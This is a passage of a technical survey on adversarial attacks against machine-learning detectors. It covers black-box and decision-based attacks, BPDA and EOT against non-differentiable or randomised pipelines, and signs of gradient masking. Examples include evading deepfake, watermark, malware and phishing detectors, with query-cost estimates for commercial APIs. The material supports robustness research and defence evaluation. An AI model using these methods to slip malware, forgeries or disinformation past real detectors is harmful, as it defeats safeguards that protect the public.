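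Such a poor estimate is still useful because an attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. Take a linear detector with 150,528 weights of equal size. With 50 pairs, about 50.7% of the estimated signs are right, hardly better than guessing. With about 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 queries, 55% are right, and a signed step lowers the logit a tenth as much as it would with the true gradient. That is enough if the perturbation budget is ten times what a white-box attacker would need.

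Random directions save queries only if the attacker can make up for the missing gradient with a larger perturbation. Without that slack, getting 90% of the signs right would take almost 500,000 queries, more than central differences need to measure every input.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their attacks on Inception-v3. Each attack aimed for a random wrong label and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). When the attacker could see the scores for every label, the attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or one for every 23 pixel values. When the attacker could see only the top label and its score, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624.

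### Searching without an estimate

An attacker can also skip estimating the gradient and keep whatever changes help. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called SimBA. The attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed set, for example one colour value of one pixel, and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and drops the direction if that doesn't help either.

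An attacker without the gradient can get past the three-input detector in four queries. The first query, at $(1, 0, 1)$, returns 0.92. Raising the first input by 1 raises the score, so the attacker lowers it by 1 and gets 0.62. Raising the second input by 1 then gives $(0, 1, 1)$, which scores 0.38. That is below the threshold, and the attacker never changed the third input.

On a real image, the directions in the set are all at right angles, so no step undoes an earlier one. After $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the perturbation has a straight-line length of at most $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. The attacker can choose between a few large steps and many small ones, and halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same limit.

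SimBA works because useful directions are common. Guo and colleagues tested single-pixel directions on an ImageNet photograph and found that for 73% of them, either adding or subtracting a step lowered the correct label's probability. The figure was 98% for smooth, low-frequency patterns spread over the whole image.

"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" also tested SimBA on 1,000 images against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, counting any misclassification as a success. The single-pixel version succeeded on 98.6% of the images with an average of 1,665 queries, while the paper's own run of the NES attack succeeded on 85.4% with an average of 28,174. The low-frequency version of SimBA needed a median of 582 queries but failed slightly more often, since some images can't be attacked with smooth patterns alone. The paper also tried the single-pixel version on 50 images through Google's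 Cloud Vision service, and removed the original top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 queries.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also used random search, but kept the perturbation near the edge of the budget throughout. The attacker picks a square patch at a random position, tries a new change across it and keeps the change if the loss improves (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so early queries set the broad pattern and later ones refine it. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels.

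On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half the queries of the previous best attack of its kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it could outperform gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. This can happen because an attacker may not make the best use of the gradient, or the gradient may not point in a useful direction. Researchers therefore also use Square Attack to check for gradient masking.

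Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient estimation tends to work better on neural networks when the attacker wants the smallest possible perturbation. Gradient-free search tends to do better when the perturbation only has to stay within a fixed limit, particularly a limit on the change to each pixel.

### What the queries cost in 2026

The more recent *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares SimBA, Square Attack and its own new attack, RIBA, on the same models and images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The images included CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Each attack had access to the models' scores and succeeded if it caused any misclassification.

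| Model and budget | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
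| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The averages and medians cover only successful attacks, which makes SimBA look more efficient than it is. If each of its failures on Inception-v3 used all 10,000 queries, its average per attempt would be about 2,850. SimBA looks worse here than in its original paper partly because this comparison limits the change to each pixel, while the original paper measured total distance, which lets a few pixels change a lot.

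The drop from 11,550 queries in 2018 to a median of 31, on the same architecture and at the same budget, is not a like-for-like comparison because the 2018 attack had to produce a particular wrong label. An attacker trying to get past a detector with two verdicts is closer to the situation in the table.

RIBA saves queries by doing more work on the attacker's own computer. The attacker trains a very small network on the results of earlier queries on the same image to predict how well a perturbation will do. Between queries, the attacker makes 40 updates to this network and uses its predictions to make 120 updates to the distribution from which perturbations are drawn. RIBA also uses the logarithmic loss from ZOO, which reduced the average number of queries from 579 to 107 on a sample of CIFAR-10 images.

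Krone and colleagues also attacked a model that its developers had trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same rate as white-box PGD with up to 10,000 steps, and its successful attacks took a median of 414 queries. With so few images, the true success rates could differ by several percentage points, but the result doesn't suggest that attackers always need the gradient against a robust model.

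Attacks that use only forward passes are harder when the perturbation budget is small. Zarzecki and Arabas tried seven general-purpose optimisers, mostly evolutionary algorithms, without tuning them for this task. At a budget of 0.2 per pixel value, several of them fooled an ImageNet classifier on every test image, often at the start of the run, which suggests that strong random noise was already enough. At 0.01, none succeeded on any ImageNet image. A better search might have succeeded, but this result is what one would expect if forward-pass-only attacks need a large budget.

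### When the detector returns only a verdict

Without a score, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to a flagged input, because the detector's output stays "malicious". In a decision-based attack, the attacker therefore usually starts with an input that already passes, such as a heavily distorted version of the original, and tries to bring it closer to the original without getting it flagged.

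The attacker first uses binary search to find the decision boundary, where the verdict changes. Suppose that, for the three-input detector, the attacker has the flagged input $(1, 0, 1)$ and the passing input $(0, 1, 0)$. Each query tests the midpoint of the part of the line between them that must contain the boundary. The attacker can't see the logits in this table.

| Query | Share of the way to the passing input | Hidden logit | Verdict | The boundary lies between |
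|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | malicious | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.13 | passes | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.31 | malicious | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.09 | malicious | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | −0.02 | passes | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

The boundary is 0.714 of the way from the first endpoint to the second. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so each query can only halve the uncertainty, and finding the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance takes ten queries. An attacker with exact scores could convert the endpoints' scores to logits, 2.5 and −1, and calculate the position directly as 2.5/3.5.

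All this effort gives the attacker only the distance to the boundary along one line. To get closer to the original, the attacker also has to find a better direction. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this by trial and error. From a passing input near the boundary, the attacker takes a small random step and then a small step towards the original. If the result still passes, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise tries again, adjusting the step sizes along the way.

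The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but its search was slow. Guo and colleagues compiled a comparison of attacks on ImageNet in which it averaged 123,407 queries, about 74 times as many as SimBA, which uses the model's output scores.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) made better use of the boundary, where even a tiny change can flip the verdict. At the boundary of the three-input detector, slightly raising the first or third input gives "malicious", while slightly raising the second lets the sample pass. An attacker can get the same three signs from three verdicts there as from scores.

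HopSkipJump applies this to random directions. *Back in Black* (2021), an evaluation of black-box attacks, describes a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. Add noise to the original until the detector gives the wrong answer.
2. Use binary search to move back towards the original, stopping at the boundary.
3. Query many slightly altered copies of the boundary input and estimate the direction that leads into the passing region.
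4. Step in that direction, then search back towards the original again.

In its simplest form, the estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x + s u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the altered input passes and $-1$ if the detector flags it. If the boundary is flat over such small distances, this is surprisingly efficient. It takes only about 1.6 times as many queries as reading the exact change in score at each altered input would take for the same accuracy. Much of the cost of having only verdicts lies elsewhere, in finding a passing input to start from and returning to the boundary after every step. *Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump produced smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack and did better against several defences when both had the same number of queries.

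Estimating a score from labels alone can take many more queries. For their label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and used how often the target label remained as a substitute for its probability. They then used NES to estimate a gradient from these substitute scores. If each score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate takes 100 scores, a single step takes 5,000 queries. The attack reached a 90% success rate on 100 images, but with a median of 2.7 million queries.

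Later attacks avoid much of this work. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) searches only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes this as turning a continuous search into a discrete one, with no gradient to estimate. The attacker flips the signs for blocks of pixels and checks whether the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they had looked, with robust accuracy up to 28% lower than under PGD.

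*ADBA* (2024) saves queries when comparing two directions. Measuring the distance to the boundary in each direction to within a thousandth would take about 20 queries in total. But if a perturbation of length 0.4 evades the detector in one direction and not in the other, two queries show the attacker which direction is better, without measuring either distance.

### The same detectors with more and less access

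Comparisons across papers mix differences in access with differences in models, budgets and goals. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked the same detectors of manipulated faces in two ways, using gradients and using scores with natural evolution strategies (NES). The score-based attack was not fully black-box, because the attacker still knew how the pipeline found and cropped the face.

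Against XceptionNet, the white-box attack made 99.85% of fake frames pass as real. The average maximum change to pixel values was 0.004, about the size of a single step of the attack, so most frames can have needed only one step. The score-based attack succeeded on roughly 95% of frames, with an average of 985 queries per frame and an average maximum change of 0.045. Against a second detector, MesoNet, the white-box attack succeeded on 98% of frames with a change of 0.007, and the score-based attack succeeded on about 86% with a change of 0.063. Without the gradient, the attack therefore succeeded somewhat less often, required repeated queries, and changed pixel values by about ten times as much.

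The white-box attack does not always do better on compressed video. When Hussain and colleagues saved the videos with JPEG compression, the ordinary white-box attack on XceptionNet succeeded on 58% of frames and the score-based attack on 64%, perhaps because larger perturbations survive compression better. When they designed both attacks to survive compression, the white-box attack again did better, succeeding on 98% of frames against 84%. The gap was wider for a detector that examines seven frames together, where the white-box attack succeeded every time after compression and the score-based attack 51% of the time.

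*AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024; not the Guo of SimBA) compares two types of detector of AI-generated images and includes attacks that see only a detector's verdicts. Passive detectors look for traces that image generators leave behind, while watermark detectors look for a hidden pattern that the generator's operator added. The table shows attempts to make AI-generated images pass as real against the strongest detector of each type.

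| Access | Attack | DE-FAKE (passive) | Smoothed StegaStamp (watermark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internals | PGD; an attack tailored to Smoothed StegaStamp | All images pass at a budget of 0.003 | All images pass at a budget of 0.01 |
| Scores | Square Attack, up to 10,000 queries | The share that passes rises above 20% | Few images pass |
| Verdicts | HopSkipJump | All pass, with little visible change | All pass, but with large visible changes |

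HopSkipJump's 100% success rate in the bottom row does not show that verdicts are more useful than scores, because the attack starts from an image that already passes and so succeeds by design. Guo, Hu and colleagues instead measured how much its final image differed from the original. The Square Attack, by contrast, had to stay within a fixed budget. The white-box figures also need some care, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.003 is smaller than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and saving the file would round it.

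The gap between white-box and black-box attacks is widest for forgery, in which the attacker tries to make a real image look AI-generated. With full access to the detectors' internals, a perturbation budget of 0.005 was enough to fool every detector every time. Of the black-box attacks on the watermark detectors, the Square Attack almost never succeeded, and HopSkipJump badly damaged the images.

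The scores, rather than the missing gradient, may explain part of this difference. StegaStamp reads 32 bits from an image and compares them with the true watermark. The Square Attack received only the share of matching bits, which has 33 possible values and would have stayed the same after many small improvements. The white-box attacker could use the decoder's finer-grained output. Forging a watermark also requires most of the bits to match at once, which random changes are unlikely to achieve.

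### Predicting the gradient from inside the model

An attacker with the internals may also want to avoid backward passes, simply to save time. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, predict the gradient from a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes during a forward pass:

$$\hat g(x) = A\,h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state, and the attacker fits $A$ and $b$ by linear regression on examples for which they have computed the true gradient. The attacker then takes one signed step, as in the fast gradient sign method. They can save more time by stopping the forward pass at the layer that supplies the hidden state.

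In tests on language models, using predicted gradients instead of true ones raised the number of successful attacks per second by 532%. For one model, the rate of attempts rose from 5.1 to 60.5 per second, while the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Taking more steps did not help, as predicted gradients succeeded only 3.9% of the time with ten steps, compared with 35.6% for true gradients. Predicted gradients seem good enough for a rough first step, but not for guiding a longer search.

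This attack runs without a backward pass, but an outsider can't use it. The attacker has to read hidden states, which a detector's interface does not normally return, and compute real gradients to fit the regression. Ciosek and colleagues also have to fit a new predictor for each model, objective and type of input. The attack's advantage is speed for someone who already has full access, such as a company that wants to generate many test cases.

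### The size of the gap

Against ordinary image classifiers that return scores, an attacker now loses little by not having the gradient. If one PGD step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, the Square Attack's median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 takes no more than ten or eleven PGD steps. Its average of 221 queries would take under five seconds at 20 milliseconds each. Lacking the gradient would therefore barely slow an attacker who has a private copy of the detector.

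An outsider also pays for queries. Guo and colleagues reported that Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per thousand images in 2019. At that price, 221 queries would cost 33 cents and the 11,550 queries of the 2018 attack about $17. A full central-difference gradient for a 224 by 224 image would cost about $450, and 2.7 million label-only queries about $4,050. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the missing gradient. A good surrogate model may help an attacker choose better queries and reduce the bill further.

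Attacking a video multiplies the cost by the number of frames. Hussain and colleagues' test videos had about 425 frames each, so at 985 queries per frame, each video would take nearly 420,000 queries and cost about $630 at the same price. An attacker might accept that cost for one carefully prepared piece of disinformation, but not for thousands of disposable ones.

White-box attacks still have a large advantage when the attacker has little room to change the input or needs a very specific result, as in forging a watermark. An attack with full access to the model's internals can then succeed where thousands of queries fail. Query counts also omit how many queries the detector flags, which may matter more than the total to an attacker who could lose their account.

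## Detection pipelines that cannot be differentiated

The white-box attacks described so far rely on a working gradient, but many detectors don't provide one. Rounding the inputs of the three-input detector makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, yet the same altered input still evades it. If PGD fails against such a pipeline, a defender can't tell from that alone whether evasive inputs have become rarer or just harder to find. Researchers call it gradient masking when evasive inputs still exist but the gradient is missing or misleading.

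Athalye and colleagues traced unusable gradients to steps that have no useful derivative, to randomness, and to computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker with access to the model's internals can work around each of these, though not always well.

### Steps without a useful derivative

An image detector may compress each upload as a JPEG before passing it to its model. JPEG compression represents each small block of the image as a list of numbers and rounds them, which removes the gradient just as rounding does in the three-input detector. White-box attackers usually get around this by compressing the image but computing the gradient as if compression had left it unchanged.

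Some steps only appear to have no derivative. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around thirteen published defences. One of these defences kept only the largest coefficients of the transform used in JPEG. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote that step in a differentiable form, and their attack then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, about the same as the 15 needed to fool an undefended model.

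A filter for banned images may hash each picture, reducing it to a short fingerprint, and compare the fingerprint with a list. Each bit of the fingerprint might record whether one patch is brighter than the average. The bit jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient, but it is computed from the difference in brightness, which an attacker who knows the hash can differentiate instead. With a cryptographic hash, changing any part of the file scrambles the whole fingerprint, so there is no useful gradient to find. The attacker doesn't need one, because any harmless change to the file defeats an exact match.

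A malware detector made of decision trees might check whether a program imports more than 20 functions. This threshold gives no useful gradient, but anyone who has the tree can read the number 20. When a detector combines hundreds of trees, their thresholds interact. The attacker can then give all the trees to an optimisation solver, or run the detector repeatedly on modified programs and keep the changes that help evade detection.

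Parsing poses a different problem, because most changes to a file's bytes stop it from opening. An attacker can compute the gradient for the bytes that reach the model, then run the real parser to discard broken candidates. The attack on Gmail's file-type router combined gradients and forward passes in a similar way.

A text-based phishing filter first splits its input into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words with no intermediate values between them. The model then converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to those numbers and use the gradients to rank possible replacement tokens. For language-model safeguards, however, Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable and recommended searching in the text itself.

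The same filter might also call an outside tool, for example to look up the age of a web address. An attacker with full access to the filter's parameters still can't differentiate through that lookup. They can record the tool's answer, treat it as a constant and differentiate the rest of the filter, which works as long as their changes to the input don't change the answer.

In many of these cases, the attacker can target one differentiable component instead of differentiating the final verdict. For example, some detectors of AI-generated images have no trained classifier. They run the image through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and assume that a generator's own images are easier to rebuild. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on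 the autoencoder, which is differentiable. The attack raises the reconstruction error of a fake image until the detector can no longer distinguish it from a real one.

### Approximating the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues called their general answer to missing derivatives backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Write the pipeline as $f(T(x))$, where $T$ is the awkward step and $f$ is the differentiable model after it. The attacker runs the real $T$ on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function $g$ that behaves similarly:

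$$\nabla_x f(T(x)) \;\approx\; J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = T(x)}$$

$J_g(x)$ is the table of derivatives of $g$. Many preprocessing steps only clean up the input, so $T(x)$ stays close to $x$. Then $g$ can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and $J_g$ drops out of the formula. The attacker computes the model's gradient at the processed input and uses it to alter the original input.

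Quantisation, which restricts each value to a few levels, is a simple example. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it for $k$ levels between 0 and 1 as

$$T(x_i) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x_i + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

Suppose the three-input detector, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, quantises each input to one of five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). The malicious input is $(0.45, 0.55, 0.30)$, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. The true gradient is zero, but the substitute gradient of the logit equals the weights, so each step of 0.05 lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second.

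| Step | Input | After quantisation | Logit | Score |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.30) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 2 | (0.35, 0.65, 0.20) | (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) | −0.125 | 0.47 |

The first step has no effect on the score, so an attacker following the true gradient would not have taken it. The substitute gradient keeps the same direction, and the second step moves two inputs across a cut-off. An attacker without the weights could also succeed by taking larger steps. Lowering the first input by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.53, and then raising the second by 0.1 reduces it to 0.47.

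The attacker has to keep the real $T$ on the forward pass, because the finished input must fool the real pipeline. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients, because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient.

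BPDA worked well against thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. The paper that proposed the defence included an attack for these discrete values, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA left 0%. For a version of the defence that also trained on adversarial inputs, BPDA cut accuracy from 80% to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

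A step without a derivative can still make a detector safer if it removes the perturbation. Chen, Wu and colleagues converted the handwritten digits in MNIST to pure black and white. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, an attack can't push a pixel darker than 0.2 or lighter than 0.8 across the cut-off, and most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white. They could therefore certify a minimum accuracy against every attack within the budget, whether or not it uses gradients.

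Quantisation did not substantially improve robustness on CIFAR-10, even when Chen, Wu and colleagues chose the levels to fit the data. The pixel values in CIFAR-10 spread over the whole range, so many lie near a cut-off between levels. Using fewer levels would protect more pixels but destroy more of the picture.

### Averaging over randomness

A detector can also resize each picture by a random amount, or switch off random parts of its network. Each run then has a gradient, but it changes from run to run, so a perturbation fitted to one run may fail on the next.

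Expectation over transformation, or EOT, aims at the average result instead. If $t$ is a random change to the input, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Suppose the three-input detector drops each input with probability 1/2. One draw might give a logit gradient of $(2, 0, 0)$ and another $(0, -1, 0.5)$. Over many draws, the average approaches $(1, -0.5, 0.25)$, which has the right sign for every input.

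One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked resized a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random on a 331-pixel-wide background, giving 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with expectation over transformation (EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

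Attackers can combine the two methods. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a detector that shifts images at random by whole pixels. The attack uses BPDA for the shift and averages over ten random draws at each step. Of the attacks tested, it was the strongest on two datasets but slightly weaker than plain PGD on the third.

Randomness also makes attacks without gradients harder, because the attacker can no longer tell whether a lower score came from the latest change or from chance. Averaging 20 runs for each score multiplies the number of queries by 20. But randomness has a drawback for the operator too, because an attacker may be able to submit the same file repeatedly. If an altered file has a 10% chance of passing on each try, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

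### Gradients that vanish or explode

A gradient can vanish even in a very small model. Multiplying all the weights of the original three-input detector by 100 leaves every verdict the same but raises the logit for $(1, 0, 1)$ from 2.5 to 250. The score is then so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - 1$, so it is zero and PGD stops. An attacker with access to the model's internals can avoid this by attacking the logit directly.

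In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Under their improved version of PGD, the model's accuracy was 79.67% when the attack used the usual loss and 41.16% when it used a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits.

Long computations have the same problem for a different reason. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of one stage after another, so the product can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend, a defence from 2018, used a generative model to rebuild each image step by step before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline as too difficult to differentiate and too expensive. Athalye and colleagues skipped the rebuilding on the backward pass with BPDA, and accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%. (Memory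 is another limit for such pipelines, particularly those that use diffusion models.)

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar case. These classifiers first fit a small set of parameters to each input and then classify the parameters. The gradient vanished inside the fitting loop, and ordinary white-box attacks did badly. BPDA significantly reduced accuracy, which showed that useful adversarial directions existed despite the vanishing gradient.

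If the hard-to-differentiate step $g$ only changes inputs that look unusual, an attacker can avoid it by searching among inputs that it does not change. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation. The attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then differentiates $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$. For a defence that rebuilds images with a generator, $h$ can be the generator, because a perfect rebuilding step would return the generator's own images unchanged.

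### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks completely broke six of those seven, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh.

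The attacks only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which rebuilds images with a generator. Defense-GAN altered adversarial images that a perfect version would have left unchanged, because its search for the closest image the generator could produce was imperfect. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained the model on adversarial inputs, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the claimed level.

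These results are strong evidence that a missing gradient had made defences look safer than they were. They don't show that BPDA or EOT will break any given pipeline, because researchers adapted each attack to its target by hand. Two years later, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences they tried. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

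### When forward passes work better

BPDA needs a smooth function that approximates the non-differentiable step. Compression and quantisation have an obvious approximation because their output is close to their input. A large set of decision trees or a chain of parsing rules may not have one, and Suya and colleagues describe differentiable approximations of such models as an open question. In such cases, an attacker with the weights can do better by running the pipeline than by trying to differentiate it.

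The clearest example is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defence that keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept, making the output jump. The network has a gradient between jumps, but it describes the network's behaviour only very close to the current input.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 models with k-WTA | Accuracy left |
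|---|---:|
| Result reported with the defence | 52.4% |
| Best gradient attack in Croce and Hein's test suite | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| Square Attack, 30 runs | 7.40% |
| PGD with a gradient estimated from forward passes | 0.16% |

The last attack came from Tramèr and colleagues, who had the model's weights. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the slope from 20,000 small perturbations of the input. Averaging over these nearby points smooths out the jumps and shows the general direction in which the score falls, which was more useful than the exact derivative at a single point.

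The attack takes about two million forward passes per image. At the 2019 price of Google's Cloud Vision service, an outsider would pay around $3,000 for these, and the operator would have many chances to notice. Someone with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time, so having the weights is still an advantage even though the attack never uses the exact gradient.

Attacks that need only forward passes are not always the best alternative. Against randomised models, Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 1,000 iterations and averaged 20 runs to decide whether to keep each change. Square Attack left one such model with 78.61% accuracy, while PGD with 20 averaged gradients left it with 48.81%. More queries might have narrowed the gap, but the gradient-based attack used the noisy runs more effectively.

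*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes how a fully differentiable front end can still mask gradients, and how black-box attacks may do badly against a detector that picks at random among several models with such front ends. Testers of that detector have both weak gradients and noisy scores.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that alters a model's scores to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from them. It reduced the success of four attacks without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, but added about 15% to prediction time. The defence may be worth using against outsiders who read scores, but it offers less protection against someone who uses only the verdict, or who holds the model and can presumably read the scores before they are altered.

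### Warning signs

A black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack is the clearest sign of gradient masking. An attacker with access to the system's internals can also run every black-box attack, so if the black-box attack does better, the gradient attack must have missed adversarial inputs.

The published tests of thermometer encoding already contained this sign. The designers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy on the version trained on adversarial inputs, but a transfer attack from another model left only 67%. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs:

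- A single gradient step does better than many. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

The last sign is easy to check, because an attacker with no limit can replace the input with anything. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies models that read marks on ballots. One gradient attack left a model with 16% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, which is enough to turn any mark into any other image. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a defence with a reported accuracy of almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. That budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and a model sorting identical pictures into ten equally common categories would be right 10% of the time.

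AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, makes a black-box attack part of routine testing. It runs three attacks that use gradients alongside the black-box Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack to search without local gradients, so gradient masking alone doesn't stop it.

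Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models, and all but one had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. Square Attack alone brought accuracy below the reported figure for 17 of them, including all nine MNIST models. It was seldom the strongest attack on photographs, where it is mainly useful as a check on the other three attacks.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues automated this check in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. An entry gets a warning when Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. When they wrote the paper, k-WTA was the only entry with the warning.

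RobustBench avoids many harder cases by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues say that no standard test works reliably on these models, and that attacks that don't use gradients generally perform worse than those that do. They also knew of no defence that had achieved competitive robustness just by having zero gradients. Real detectors often have the excluded features, so their operators have to design their own tests.

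Researchers now often cite weak results from Square Attack as evidence that a defence does not mask gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) both do this. The second paper tests a malware detector that quantises its inputs. Square Attack succeeded against that detector 24.3% of the time with up to 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJump 18.7% of the time with up to 3,000. These results are reassuring, but a longer or better-adapted search might succeed more often, as 30 runs did against k-WTA.

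A check for gradient masking also has to test the part of the pipeline that might mask the gradient. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector of adversarial inputs that ranks each measurement against stored examples, a step with no useful derivative. BPDA reduced the detector's robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4% when it ran alone. The separate check for masking used SimBA with 1,000 queries, but SimBA used the image classifier's output, not the detector's score, so the check provides little evidence of whether the detector masks gradients.

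*DIGN* (2026) tests its randomised defence as a whole. Accuracy was 75.81% under a version of BPDA and 75.69% under Square Attack. Each Square Attack query returned the average of 20 predictions, so 5,000 queries could take 100,000 forward passes per image. The two results agree closely, which is better evidence of robustness than either alone, although randomness could have weakened both attacks.

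Warning signs can also mislead. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a network that locates objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy from 0.528 to 0.042, while a stronger attack with 100 steps reduced it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were sound. Both attacks were designed to make detections disappear, and the stronger one removed 89% of them, compared with 29% for the weaker one. The difference in accuracy between the attacks is also smaller than the variation between runs on unaltered images, which was up to 0.03. Demontis, Carlini and colleagues (2021) sort failed attacks by their cause, which helps more in such cases than comparing success rates.

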